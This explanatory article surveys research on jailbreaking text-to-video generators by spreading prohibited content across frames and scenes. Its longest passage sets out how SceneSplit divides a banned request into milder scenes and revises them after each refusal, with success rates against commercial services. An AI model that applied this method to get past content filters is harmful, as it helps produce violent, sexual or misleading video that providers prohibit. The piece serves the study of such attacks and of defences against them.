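# Attacks on text-to-video generators that spread prohibited content across frames and scenes

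## How text-to-video generators work and where safety checks sit

A text-to-video generator produces a video clip from a written description, called a prompt. An image-to-video generator continues a supplied picture into a clip, guided by a written instruction. Companies sell access to both as online services and prohibit content such as graphic violence, sexual material, and the likenesses of people who never agreed to appear. They use automatic checks before and after the generator to try to enforce these rules.

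Since 2025, researchers have published attacks that get around these checks by using the order of events in a video, which a photograph lacks. In this technique, called temporal decomposition, the attacker divides a prohibited request into parts that follow one another in time. Each part looks acceptable alone, but the finished sequence shows what the rule forbids. For example, if a service bans videos of a vase being broken, a user might ask only for the moments before and after the break. Whether such a request works depends on how the generator makes a clip and what each check examines.

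A frame is a single still, a shot is an uninterrupted run of frames, and a scene is one or more shots that form a unit of the story. A generated clip can hold several shots but is too short for a long story. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, which became generally available on 5 November 2026, produces between 3 and 15 seconds at a time, according to Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, cuts video generation price by 30%* (2026); its predecessor, Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash, stopped at 10. Anyone who wants a longer film has to join clips. Text-to-video and image-to-video now differ only by a setting. Google's documentation describes 1.1 Flash as a single model that accepts text alone, text with a reference image, or two images that fix the first and last frame while the model generates the transition.

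### From noise to a finished clip

Most current generators use diffusion, in which a network turns random noise into a picture or clip by gradually removing the noise. Google's *Veo 3 Tech Report* outlines this process for Veo, an earlier line of Google video models.

Text-to-video generators work with compressed video because learning on raw pixels is inefficient. Five seconds of 720p video at 24 frames per second contain about 330 million colour values. A pair of networks called an autoencoder handles the compression. One network turns the clip into a much smaller array of numbers, the latent representation, and the other turns such an array back into frames. The array has axes for time, height and width, so it represents the whole clip rather than a single picture.

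In training, the engineers take the latent representation of a real clip, add random noise to it, and adjust a further network until it can remove the noise, with the clip's caption as a guide. To make a new clip, the system starts from an array of pure noise with the dimensions of a full clip. The network removes some of the noise, then works on its own result, and repeats this until a clean array remains for the decoder to turn into frames. Peng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Safe Boundaries*, express the process as a product of steps. With the starting noise z_T written out, it reads:

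p(z_0, …, z_{T−1} | z_T, d) = ∏ p(z_{t−1} | z_t, d), for t from 1 to T

Here d is the prompt, z_t is the noisy array with t denoising steps left, and z_0 is the clean array. The index t counts denoising steps, not frames, so each z_t represents the entire clip at a different noise level.

So the generator develops all the frames together, and at each step the network computes each part of the clip with reference to the other parts. If a vase lies in pieces at the end of a clip, that affects how it looks at the beginning, as much as the other way round. The network also uses the whole prompt at every step, so a phrase about the last second affects the first. Early systems instead produced frames one at a time or interpolated between them, and Peng and colleagues note that these systems' clips were short and held together poorly.

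It is less certain how well this description fits any given commercial product. Google documents joint denoising for Veo 3. For its newer line, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes the architecture only as "transformer-based", meaning that it uses a type of network that relates each part of its input to the others. Peng and colleagues attribute joint denoising to modern generators in general, but they could not inspect the inner workings of the commercial ones they tested.

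### Why a generator supplies events nobody asked for

Temporal consistency means that neighbouring frames agree with one another, so objects persist and changes unfold gradually. Generators learn it from real footage, in which a standing vase tips, falls and hits the floor before it lies in shards. A network trained to restore such clips from noise tends to produce the intermediate stages too, because clips without them would not resemble its training data.

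Prompts always leave things out. Google describes the task as depicting what the user specified while "filling in all of the underspecified aspects of the scene". The captions in Veo's training data vary in detail, so the network was presumably trained on many clips whose captions mention only part of what happens. If a prompt describes a vase rocking at the edge of a table and, later, shards on the floor, the generator has to fill in the seconds between, and it will most likely show the vase breaking even though the prompt never mentions it.

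A generator can produce the kind of unsafe video an attacker wants even when the user didn't intend it. Google gives the example of a user who asks for a video of a civil conflict, which a generator could depict in many ways, and receives extreme gore.

Text-to-video models tend to fill in a coherent transition between two described moments, though this tendency differs between models and probably strengthens as they get better at continuous motion. Peng and colleagues write that temporal consistency "forces" the model to generate the transition, which is too strong. Google reports that Veo 3 has a bias towards cinematic footage with frequent camera cuts, and a cut can go coherently from a whole vase to a broken one without showing the break. Mediasat reports that Google acknowledges Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash still has trouble with complex physics and fast sports action, although that version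 makes far fewer unwanted jump cuts during continuous camera moves.

### The chain of checks

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Two Frames Matter*, write a complete video service as one formula:

Y = f_post(g(f_pre(X)))

The formula runs from the inside out, starting with X, the user's prompt. The filter f_pre checks the prompt before any video is generated and either accepts or refuses it. The generator g turns an accepted prompt into a raw video, which f_post then checks. Y is what the user receives, either a video or a refusal. For an image-to-video service, X also includes the supplied picture, so f_pre has to check that too.

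Chen and colleagues also use f_pre and f_post for the verdicts of the two checks, with 0 for a pass and 1 for a block. An attack succeeds only if both verdicts are 0 and the video breaks the rule. These requirements can conflict, since a prompt mild enough to pass both checks may produce equally mild footage.

Peng and colleagues describe a typical prompt check as one that looks for words on a list or runs the text through a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into safe and unsafe. The typical output check they describe is a frame check, which samples stills from the finished video, classifies each one separately, and rejects the whole clip if any still fails. A sequence check would instead judge the ordered clip, or the full set of scene descriptions, as a whole. The attacks target what the prompt and frame checks miss. However, Peng and colleagues' description is an assumption about defenders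 that no provider has confirmed in these terms.

OpenAI has published the most detail about its safety checks. Its *Sora 2 System Card* (30 September 2025) describes text and image classifiers that block prompts and a second stage that blocks finished videos. The second stage combines classifiers for child sexual abuse material with a "reasoning monitor", a model trained to reason about the content rules from text and images. The system scans video frames, audio transcripts and written descriptions of the scene. OpenAI tested it by collecting thousands of adversarial prompts, running them through a version of the generator without refusals, and counting how much of the unsafe output the checks stopped. The share ranged from 95.1% for violence and gore to 99.7% for self-harm. OpenAI did not report how many of those test videos spread their harm over time. It also did not specify whether the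 monitor receives frames one by one or as an ordered set; OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* says only that the checks run "across multiple video frames". A written description of the scene could in principle record the order of events, which would make the system a partial sequence check, but this is a guess. OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on 26 April 2026 and set 24 September 2026 as the end date for developer access, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

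Google confirms that Veo has both input and output filters but gives few details about either. Google Cloud tells developers in its *Responsible AI and usage guidelines* (as of June 2026) that filters assess prompts and input images, and that if they receive fewer videos than they requested, they should conclude that a filter withheld the rest. Google DeepMind's May 2026 model card for Gemini Omni Flash mentions "advanced production filters" but doesn't specify whether they run before or after the generator. Vercel, which resells access to the model, states that the filters cover both prompts and generated video and vary by region.

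The available evidence about safety checks in the large Chinese services comes from attackers. Chen and colleagues list which of the models they considered have built-in checks, but they don't say how they found out.

| Service or model | Prompt check | Output check | Who says so, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 (withdrawn) | Yes | Yes | OpenAI, September 2025 |
| Veo | Yes | Yes | Google Cloud, June 2026 |
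| Gemini Omni Flash | Yes, per reseller | Yes, per reseller | Vercel, undated |
| PixVerse V5 | Yes | Yes | Chen and colleagues, March 2026 |
| Seedance 1.0 Pro | Yes | Yes | Chen and colleagues, March 2026 |
| Hailuo 02 | No | Yes | Chen and colleagues, March 2026 |
| Kling 2.1 Master | No | Yes | Chen and colleagues, March 2026 |
| Wan, CogVideoX, HunyuanVideo (open source) | No | No | Chen and colleagues, March 2026 |

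The Kling entry may be wrong. *T2VSafetyBench* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) attributed an earlier Kling version's low rate of politically sensitive videos to a text detector that refused certain keywords. Kling's developers may have dropped the detector between versions, or one of the two teams may have misjudged why prompts were refused, since it could not observe the cause. In the open-source models, f_pre and f_post do nothing, so an "attack" tests only what the generator will produce.

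### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

A jailbreak is a request reworded or restructured so that it passes a system's checks and still yields content the provider prohibits. Chen and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both study jailbreaks in a black-box setting. In this setting, the attacker, like any paying customer, can submit a prompt and see whether a refusal or a video comes back, but has no access to the model's parameters, its training data or the workings of the filters.

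Cost limits such an attacker more than it limits someone attacking a chatbot. Google charges $0.07 per second for 720p video from Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, so a 15-second clip costs about a dollar and trying thousands of variants would cost thousands of dollars. Peng and colleagues therefore assume a fixed budget of videos, and they allow the attacker a separate language model to draft and revise prompts cheaply.

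The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate: the share of test requests for which a video is returned and a judge rates it unsafe. For N requests,

attack success rate = (100 / N) × Σ f(Y_i)

where f(Y_i) is 1 if the judge rates the i-th result unsafe and 0 otherwise. (Chen and colleagues print the fraction upside down, as N/100, evidently by mistake.) A refusal counts as 0. If an attacker sends 700 requests, receives 400 videos, and the judge finds 210 of them unsafe, the rate is 30%, not 52.5%. The judge in Chen and colleagues' experiments is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images as well as text. It rates stills taken every half second from five-second clips, and one unsafe still makes the whole video unsafe, a procedure with consequences for what the number can show.

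### T2VSafetyBench

Most of the test requests in this literature come from T2VSafetyBench, which Miao and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. It contains 5,151 prompts. The team drew 2,841 from four existing collections. The largest is VidProM, a record of 1.67 million prompts that real users had sent to video generators. Another is a set of unsafe images, for which the researchers wrote the prompts themselves. GPT-4 generated another 1,558 prompts, which people screened and edited. The remaining 752 came from automated jailbreak methods that other researchers had built for image generators.

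The benchmark sorts its prompts into four categories with 14 subdivisions. Content safety covers pornography, borderline pornography, violence, gore and disturbing content. Legal and rights-related risks cover public figures, discrimination, political sensitivity, and copyright and trademark infringement. Societal risks cover illegal activities and misinformation. Temporal risks cover sequential action, dynamic variation and coherent contextual risk; in all three, the harm emerges from the order of the frames.

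Miao and colleagues ran a subset of 689 prompts on nine generators of the time. Human reviewers rated 18.9% of Open-Sora-Plan's videos unsafe, the lowest rate, and 61.9% of Open-Sora's, the highest. Open-Sora-Plan has no means of detecting unsafe content, and the researchers attribute much of its low rate to its frequent failure to depict what the prompt described. A low rate can therefore reflect either good checks or a poor generator, and safety that results from poor generation disappears as generators improve.

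Later teams sometimes modify the benchmark. Chen and colleagues kept only unique prompts in natural language, because the benchmark mixes plain prompts with ones that a jailbreak method had altered. They then drew 50 at random from each of the 14 subdivisions, 700 in all. Only 150 of those 700 belong to the temporal category, and many of the others describe things that a single frame could show.

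## What it means for harm to lie in the sequence

T2VSafetyBench has a temporal category because a video can break a rule even if no single frame does. But some clips that researchers present as temporal attacks contain a frame that would break a rule on its own. Others never show the prohibited event, and people can reasonably disagree about whether those clips break a rule at all.

### Three kinds of harm

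Suppose a clip has frames x_1 to x_M, and an imaginary judge who knows the rule and makes no mistakes can look at one frame or watch the whole clip in order. J(x_i) is 1 if frame i alone breaks the rule, and J(x_1, …, x_M) is 1 if the ordered clip does. Otherwise, each value is 0.

A clip has frame-visible harm if

J(x_i) = 1 for at least one i.

This holds whether or not the prompt mentions the violation. A clip has sequence-only harm if

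J(x_1, …, x_M) = 1, but J(x_i) = 0 for every i.

Harm is implied when a clip leaves out a harmful event but viewers infer from what comes before and after that it happened. Neither the individual frames nor the movement between them shows the event, so the clip breaks a rule against suggesting the event but not one against showing it.

The imaginary judge looks at every frame, but real checks don't. Miao and colleagues gave their automatic judge one frame per second, or about one in 24 at a common frame rate. If the sample misses a violation that lasts a tenth of a second, the harm is still frame-visible, and denser sampling would find it. Checking more frames doesn't help with sequence-only harm, because each additional frame also passes on its own.

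### The vase, broken three ways

Suppose the rule is that no video may show a vase being broken. A clip opens with a cat beside a vase on a table and ends with shards on the floor, but the frames in between can vary.

In one version, the cat pushes the vase off the table and the camera follows it down. For a few frames, pieces fly outward from the point of impact. Anyone who saw one of those frames would know the vase was breaking, so the harm is frame-visible, even if the prompt mentioned only the vase, the cat and the shards.

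Now suppose that the cat leans on the vase, a crack opens down the middle, and the halves slide apart across the tabletop before the clip cuts to shards on the floor. The rule prohibits only the breaking, so it allows each still of a whole, cracked, or broken vase, any of which could come from a film about mending pottery. This is sequence-only harm, because viewers see the vase break only when the frames run in order.

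Finally, the video might hold on the vase and the cat, then cut to the shards without showing the break. The shards could belong to another vase, or someone could have dropped this one an hour later. Most viewers would still blame the cat, which makes this a case of implied harm.

| Version | Does any still show the break? | Does the ordered clip show it? | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vase smashes on camera | Yes | Yes | Frame-visible |
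| The vase slowly splits | No | Yes | Sequence-only |
| The clip cuts from whole vase to shards | No | No | Implied |

The slow split is contrived, since vases don't usually break like that. Physical destruction tends to be visible in at least one frame, so a temporal attack on a rule against violence will probably often produce harm that a single frame shows. Harm that appears only in the sequence arises more naturally from writing, gestures and transformations.

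The kind of harm also depends on the rule. If the rule prohibited any picture of a broken vase, all three clips would have frame-visible harm, because all three end with the vase in shards.

Whether the harm lies in the sequence doesn't depend on how the attacker arranged the request. *Jailbreaking on Text-to-Video Models via Scene Splitting Strategy* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that divides one request into several scenes. In its example for gore, one scene openly calls for dead bodies. A video that follows the description will show them in a single frame, however mild the surrounding scenes are.

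### The benchmark's temporal risks

T2VSafetyBench applies one criterion to all three of its temporal risks: the whole sequence must present unsafe content "through continuity between frames".

Sequential action risk is sequence-only harm restricted to actions. It covers clips in which the continuous action is harmful but stills taken from it are not. The slowly splitting vase would be an example.

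Dynamic variation risk covers clips that reveal unsafe content by turning one thing into another over time. One of the benchmark's illustrations turns a person into an animal. A picture of either is harmless, and the insult lies in the change from one to the other. However, a smooth transformation also passes through a half-human, half-animal stage, and a single still from that stage might be insulting enough to fail. Another illustration ends on a demon. The benchmark has a separate category for disturbing content that includes horror elements, so the last frame of that clip might break a rule on its own. Dynamic variation therefore includes both harm that appears only in the sequence and harm that is visible in a single frame.

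Coherent contextual risk covers unsafe content that appears when the viewer links elements shown at different times. Miao and colleagues give harmful subtitles as an example, but this fits only if the offensive text runs across several frames, because a subtitle that is offensive in full on one frame is frame-visible. This subdivision comes closest to implied harm, since Miao and colleagues want models to consider the "potential implications of the entire sequence". But none of the three definitions mentions an event that the clip omits.

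Human reviewers and the automatic judge, GPT-4o, agreed less about coherent contextual risk than about any of the other 13 subdivisions. The correlation between their ratings was 0.627, compared with 0.752 for sequential action and 0.702 for dynamic variation. Miao and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o has trouble understanding content that emerges from links over time. On all nine generators, however, it rated more of these videos unsafe than people did, so it doesn't seem to have simply overlooked the harm. For Pika, GPT-4o flagged 43.1% and people flagged 18.1%. GPT-4o was told to judge only the stills, but it also received the original prompt and may have read the intended message into footage that viewers found harmless.

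### Hard cases

**Reversed frames.** A frame check of every still blocks the clip if any still fails, so it computes the maximum of J(x_1), ..., J(x_M), which is the same whatever order the frames are in. If the clip of the slowly splitting vase plays backwards, the halves slide together and the crack closes, which the rule permits. The frame check has to give both clips the same verdict, so if it blocks the original, it also wrongly blocks the reversed clip.

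Playing a clip backwards can show that a harm is sequence-only, but it cannot rule that out. If the violation disappears, it depended on the order of the frames. A violation that survives reversal may still be sequence-only. For example, under a rule against shaking a vase, no still would show shaking, but the clip would break the rule whether played forwards or backwards.

But when the vase smashes on camera, a still of the flying shards looks like breakage whether the clip runs forward or backward, so a frame check would block the reversed clip too. Whether it should depends on whether the rule counts a vase reassembling itself in mid-air as a vase being broken.

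**A word spread over several frames.** In one of Miao and colleagues' illustrations, a billboard displays half of a swear word and then the other half. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TempJail*, got a similar result on a television in a living room by supplying an image with the first letters and letting the generator continue it. If each group of letters replaces the previous one, no frame contains the whole word, so the harm is sequence-only. If the letters accumulate, the final frame contains the whole word, so the harm is frame-visible.

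The word counts as sequence-only harm because every letter appears on screen, even though the viewer has to assemble it from memory. The harm in the cut from vase to shards is implied, since the viewer has to supply the break, which is never shown.

In neither example does the harm lie entirely in the sequence. The first group of letters in each is itself a common written insult, so a strict frame check could reasonably reject the opening frame.

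In one of Lee and colleagues' example videos, a man walking through a forest drops a small object among dry leaves, and a wisp of smoke rises from the spot as he walks away. Suppose a rule prohibits showing someone start a forest fire. If the smoke begins to rise while the object is in view, the clip comes close to showing ignition. On this reading, the harm is sequence-only because no single still does the same. A still of the man's open hand shows littering at most, and a still of the smoke doesn't show who caused it.

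A rule against showing arson is harder to apply. Arson requires intent, and the clip contains no evidence of it. A film warning hikers about cigarette ends could use the same shots. The clip doesn't show the blaze either. Unlike the breaking vase, the blaze would come after the clip ends, so no later shot confirms it. The clip at most implies the arson and the blaze.

Another example from Lee and colleagues, listed under misinformation, shows smoke rising from the summit of a well-known volcano and residents leaving the village below. The footage would be unobjectionable as fiction. It misleads only if viewers take it for a report and the volcano is quiet.

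The verdict therefore has to be something like J(x_1, …, x_M, w), where w stands for facts about the world and the way someone presents the clip. Even a sequence check that interpreted the footage perfectly would need w. Once the judge has w, the harm isn't really sequence-only, because a single still of the smoking summit conveys the same false claim, although the fleeing residents make it more convincing.

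### Does implying an event count as showing it?

Lee and colleagues present the forest and volcano clips as unsafe, although the clips only suggest harmful content. In their experiments, an attack succeeds if GPT-4o rates the video at least 60 out of 100 for harmfulness.

The definitions in T2VSafetyBench are less consistent. Its summary of illegal activities refers to videos "depicting illegal acts". If breaking vases were a crime, that wording would exclude the cut from vase to shards, but the longer explanation of the category would include it because it covers content that "describes or implies" illegal actions. Miao and colleagues based their categories on the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic and a survey of dozens of AI safety practitioners. They don't explain the difference, which may be a drafting error.

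For other categories, the definition determines whether implying the content is enough to break the rule. Borderline pornography consists of innuendo and erotic suggestion without explicit depiction, so the implication itself is the violation. Gore requires scenes of excessive blood or severe injury, so a clip that cuts away before the injury and never returns to it doesn't qualify. A rule about the likenesses of public figures depends on whether the person is recognisable on screen.

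The main argument for treating an implied event as a depicted one is that viewers come away believing the same thing. If a rule is meant to stop videos from spreading a message, such as an insult or praise for a crime, a well-placed cut can still convey that message in full. The strength of this argument depends partly on how reliably viewers infer the missing event, which both film theorists and psychologists have studied.

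### What viewers add to a cut

The best-known claim about meaning from juxtaposed shots is the Kuleshov effect, named after the Soviet filmmaker Lev Kuleshov. In the 1910s or 1920s he is supposed to have combined one shot of an actor's expressionless face with shots of a bowl of soup, a dead woman or girl, and a child playing. Viewers reportedly saw hunger, grief or joy in the same face. Neither the footage nor any detailed account of the procedure has survived, so the original demonstration is weak evidence for the effect.

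Later experiments have had mixed results. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Reexamining the Kuleshov effect* that most participants in Stephen Prince and Wayne Hensley's 1992 replication attempt saw no emotion in the face. Several later teams did find an effect, mostly with photographs or unrelated video clips. Cao and colleagues filmed their own material so that the face and the scene appeared to share a setting. Their 59 viewers rated neutral faces more negatively when paired with a frightening scene and more positively when paired with a happy one. Another 31 people gave similar ratings in a brain scanner.

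Szaszkó and Loebus (2026), in *Context shapes evaluation of emotional valence, not emotional categorization*, removed the usual cues that connect two shots. Their 32 participants looked at a photograph, rated it, and then watched a neutral face that stared straight at the camera. On a scale from 1 (negative) to 7 (positive), they rated the faces only very slightly higher after pleasant photographs (3.98 on average) than after unpleasant ones (3.87). The photographs had no detectable effect on which emotion participants named. Szaszkó and Loebus think the missing continuity may explain the result, and they describe their study as a test of the effect's limits rather than a full replication.

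Together, the experiments suggest that a cut can change what people see in a shot, especially when the two shots seem to belong to the same place and time. Viewing experience may also matter. Cao and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which experienced film viewers linked separate shots into one story and first-time viewers did not.

The Kuleshov effect, however, concerns the emotion that viewers read into a face, while the vase example concerns whether they believe an event took place, so research on event completion is more relevant. Papenmeier, Brockhoff and Huff (2019), in *Filling the gap despite full attention*, showed 64 students short football clips that cut from a player about to kick or throw the ball to a wider view of the pitch. In half the clips, the researchers removed the last four frames (160 milliseconds) before the cut, which included the moment when the player struck or released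 the ball. They told the students about this beforehand and asked them to report whether the moment was present.

Students more often claimed to have seen the missing moment if the next shot showed its consequence, such as the ball in flight, than if it showed something unrelated. This happened whether they answered immediately or waited until the end of the clip. In a second experiment, with 40 students, the researchers replaced the next shot with a blank white screen in half the trials, and the effect disappeared. Viewers apparently inferred the kick from its result, rather than predicting it and then mistaking the prediction for a memory.

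This suggests that viewers infer the vase's breaking mainly from the shot of the shards on the floor. If the clip stopped on the cat and the whole vase, viewers would worry about what might happen, but the later shot could lead some of them to report having seen the vase break. The same evidence also supports distinguishing the vase from the forest blaze, which viewers cannot infer from a later shot because there is none.

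In the football experiments, students still reported contact far more often when it was present than when it was missing, so viewers can to some extent tell an implied event from a visible one. The gap was very short, and the players had already begun to move towards the ball, whereas a cut from a standing vase to shards may skip several seconds. Papenmeier and colleagues describe an older experiment that suggests viewers may fill in longer gaps too. People who knew that a film had pieces missing detected few deletions in the middle of an event, however long the deletions were. *How does it end?* extends event completion to larger events made up of smaller ones, provided that viewers see the ending. None of these experiments used violent or otherwise prohibited material, so they bear only indirectly on content rules.

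### Where a rule could draw the line

An implied event shouldn't necessarily count as a depicted one, even if every viewer infers it correctly. Some rules are meant to keep people from seeing disturbing images. A viewer who infers an injury when the video cuts away hasn't seen the wound, and the director may have cut away for that reason. A provider that treated implied and depicted events alike would block the restrained version of a scene along with the graphic one.

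It is also hard to limit what counts as implication. Shards on a floor suggest a break even if no earlier frame shows a vase or a cat. If a rule prohibited any suggestion that a vase had broken, a frame check could enforce it by rejecting shards, and the harm in a cut from vase to shards would be visible in a single frame. But the rule would also prohibit videos of an archaeologist sorting fragments or a lesson on mending pottery.

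A narrower rule could prohibit videos that lead viewers to conclude that a character broke a particular vase. A shot of a cat beside the vase would pass on its own, and so would a shot of the shards. Only showing the first shot and then the second would violate the rule, so the harm under this rule lies entirely in the sequence. A check would have to estimate what ordinary viewers will conclude from an edit, and its estimate would sometimes be wrong.

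## Splitting one request into several scenes

The forest and volcano clips came from SceneSplit, an automated attack that Lee and colleagues released in September 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

SceneSplit uses a language model to turn one prohibited request into two to five scene descriptions in milder language. Under the rule against showing a vase being broken, the scenes might be a cat beside a vase on a table, the cat stretching towards it, and a startled cat among shards on the floor. The attacker submits all the scenes together as one prompt and receives a single clip. Because the prompt check receives the complete list, it could, in principle, evaluate the scenes as a whole.

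If the service refuses the prompt, or returns a video that GPT-4o rates as harmless, the language model revises only one scene, making it milder after a refusal or more explicit after a harmless video. If these revisions keep failing, the method starts again with a new split, for up to 15 attempts per request. It also stores a summary of each success to guide how it splits similar requests.

### The narrowing argument

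Lee and colleagues explain the method in terms of the "generative output space", meaning all the videos that a generator could produce from a given prompt. Their argument has three premises:

1. Each scene description alone allows a wide range of videos, and most of them are harmless.
2. The scenes together allow far fewer videos, because a video has to fit all of them.
3. Most of the videos that remain contain the prohibited story.

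If all three hold, a prompt made up of mild scenes will usually produce a prohibited video.

The second premise is partly a matter of logic. If V_1, V_2 and V_3 are the sets of videos that fit each scene, the videos that fit all three form the set V_1 ∩ V_2 ∩ V_3, which can't be larger than any of the three sets. But a smaller set of videos isn't necessarily a more harmful one. Scenes of a cat beside a vase, the cat asleep, and the same vase full of flowers the next morning would rule out most videos without suggesting that the vase broke.

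The choice of scenes therefore matters more than the narrowing. Let U mean that the vase breaks on screen, and let s_1 and s_2 be two scenes. By Bayes' rule, adding the second scene changes the odds of a break as follows:

odds(U | s_1, s_2) = odds(U | s_1) × P(s_2 | U, s_1) / P(s_2 | not U, s_1)

Adding a second scene to the request makes a break more likely only if that scene is more common in clips where the vase breaks than in clips where it doesn't. Suppose the vase breaks in 1% of clips that show a cat beside it, and shards appear in 80% of the clips with a break and 2% of the others. Asking for shards as well multiplies the odds of a break by 40 and raises its probability from 1% to about 29%. Asking for a sleeping cat instead of shards would lower the probability.

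Narrowing also happens with prompts unrelated to prohibited content. In *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling*, Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2025) compared image prompts of 250 to 450 words with versions cut to the first sentence or the first three sentences. They generated six images from each version and measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different images in a set. Longer prompts gave less variety on every model they evaluated. The images became more alike even in details the prompt didn't specify, such as the background or a person's hairstyle.

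Ruan and colleagues write the effect as

H(X | c_l) ≤ H(X | c_s)

where H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability, X is the output, and c_l and c_s are the long and short prompts. In general, extra information guarantees lower entropy only on average, because one unusual detail can make the result harder to predict. Their measurements nevertheless suggest that detailed prompts usually narrow the output, at least for images.

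The plain request for a video of a vase being broken is already narrow, so splitting it only has to restore, in milder words, some of the precision the request lost when the language model removed the explicit words.

### A test with five prompts

Lee and colleagues tested their argument by leaving scenes out. They took five SceneSplit prompts with three scenes each and generated three videos for every combination of scenes (each scene alone, each pair, and the full set), which made 105 videos in total.

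To measure how much the videos differed, they used VideoLLaMA3, a model that interprets video, to write a caption for each one. A text encoder then turned each caption into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and lower if they don't. For n captions with vectors e_1 to e_n,

divergence = 1 − [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ cos(e_i, e_j), summed over all pairs with i < j

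The divergence is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs. Three videos make three pairs, so if the similarities are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, the average is 0.80 and the divergence is 0.20. Three identical captions would give a divergence of 0.

The table shows averages over the five prompts. The last column gives the total number of unsafe videos, which is the average multiplied by five.

| Scenes in the prompt | Divergence | Unsafe videos per three | Unsafe videos in total |
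|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.219 | 0.2 | 1 of 15 |
| Second | 0.242 | 0.2 | 1 of 15 |
| Third | 0.220 | 0.4 | 2 of 15 |
| First and second | 0.151 | 0.8 | 4 of 15 |
| First and third | 0.177 | 1.0 | 5 of 15 |
| Second and third | 0.194 | 1.0 | 5 of 15 |
| All three | 0.081 | 2.2 | 11 of 15 |

Divergence fell from about 0.22 for one scene to 0.08 for three, while the number of unsafe videos rose. Of the 45 single-scene videos, 4 were unsafe, compared with 11 of the 15 from full prompts. This difference is probably too large to be explained by chance alone, and it supports the claim that these scenes are more harmful together than apart.

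However, the test is very small. Videos from the same prompt tend to be similar, so 15 videos from five prompts provide less information than 15 from separate requests would. Lee and colleagues don't name the generator or explain how they chose the five prompts. If they picked prompts that had already produced an unsafe video, that would partly explain the high count in the last row.

The test also doesn't separate the effect of the sequence from the effect of added detail. A three-scene prompt is longer than a one-scene prompt, so the divergence would probably fall for a harmless story too. The paper doesn't compare the results with shuffled scenes, to test whether order matters, or with a single description containing the same details, to test whether the division matters. It also doesn't give the divergence for the original, undivided requests.

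The first two scenes gave the lowest divergence, and so the narrowest output, but one fewer unsafe video than either of the other pairs. That difference is too small to mean much, but it fits the point that narrowing and harm are separate effects.

The third premise is that the remaining videos contain the prohibited story, not just something unsafe. Lee and colleagues compared captions of the videos from their attacks on Veo 2 with the original requests and found an average similarity of 0.53, which they call high. They give no figure for unrelated texts, so it is hard to judge whether 0.53 is high. In the divergence test, which used the same kind of encoder, captions of different videos from a single scene had an average similarity of about 0.77. A caption and a request differ in style, which would lower their similarity somewhat even if the video showed exactly what the attacker wanted.

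When the researchers asked for still milder wording, the success rate on Veo 2 rose from 78.2% to 80.9%, but the similarity fell from 0.53 to 0.51. Though small, these changes illustrate that a video can count as a success even if it has drifted from the request.

### Generators that lose track of the scenes

The argument also depends on the generator depicting every scene. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When and Where do Events Switch in Multi-Event Video Generation?*, studied how open models from the CogVideo and OpenSora families handle prompts that describe two events in order. When the researchers joined the descriptions with only "then", the video often showed mainly the first event and either left out the second or blended the two.

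*Mind the Time* (2024) had already reported similar problems. Some models showed only the first event when the prompt was highly detailed, as their developers recommended. When the prompt simply listed the events, the models produced some transitions but still merged events, showed them in the wrong order, or gave an action to the wrong character.

Liao and colleagues also varied when the network received each description during denoising. The descriptions given in roughly the first 30% of the steps largely determined which events appeared, and a new event introduced later had little effect. Since those early steps shape the whole clip, the generator may mostly combine details from a list of scenes rather than follow their order. Combining a cat, a vase and shards could still show the vase breaking, but the order of the scenes would then contribute little.

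Sometimes the resulting video is harmless. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran SceneSplit on CogVideoX-5B in *TempQ-Jail*, using clips of about two seconds, and 83.7% of its attempts passed the prompt check without producing the prohibited content. Commercial generators may follow several scenes more faithfully, but Lee and colleagues don't report how many of the described scenes appeared in their videos.

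### Results on commercial services

For their main experiment, Lee and colleagues drew 20 prompts at random from each of 11 categories in T2VSafetyBench, 220 in all. They left out the categories for public figures, copyright and coherent contextual risk. They compared SceneSplit with the benchmark's own prompts and with RPG-RT, a jailbreak method built for image generators. The table shows the attack success rates.

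| Service | Benchmark prompt | RPG-RT | SceneSplit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luma Ray2 | 39.5% | 52.3% | 77.2% |
| Hailuo | 40.9% | 55.9% | 84.1% |
| Veo 2 | 33.1% | 61.8% | 78.2% |
| Kling 1.0 | 37.2% | 57.7% | 78.6% |
| Sora 2 | 30.5% | 34.1% | 68.6% |

SceneSplit had the highest average on all five services. RPG-RT is the closer comparison because it also had up to 15 attempts per request, whereas the benchmark prompts had one. The researchers trained RPG-RT only on Veo 2 to save money. It came closest to SceneSplit on that service, about 16 points behind, so the larger gaps on the other four may partly reflect a lack of training on them.

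The averages combine categories with very different success rates. SceneSplit succeeded on 90% to 100% of the violence requests on every service, but its success rate for pornography ranged from 60% on Hailuo to 10% on Sora 2. Each category had only 20 requests, so the Sora 2 figure represents two successes.

SceneSplit didn't help requests from the two temporal subdivisions, sequential action and dynamic variation, more than the others. Averaged over the five services, the benchmark's own prompts already succeeded 54% of the time for sequential action and 50% for dynamic variation, and SceneSplit added 37 and 33 percentage points. It added 59 points for violence and 50 for illegal activities, where a single frame can often show the violation.

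### What each step contributes

Lee and colleagues also ran partial versions of the attack on the same 220 requests. The results for Veo 2 were:

| Version | Attempts per request | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prompt | 1 | 33.1% |
| Milder wording only | 1 | 30.0% |
| Division into scenes only | 1 | 37.7% |
| Division and milder wording | 1 | 42.7% |
| A fresh split after each failure | Up to 5 | 46.4% |
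| Revision of one scene after each failure | Up to 5 | 60.9% |
| Revision and fresh splits, without stored successes | Up to 15 | 69.1% |
| Full method | Up to 15 | 78.2% |

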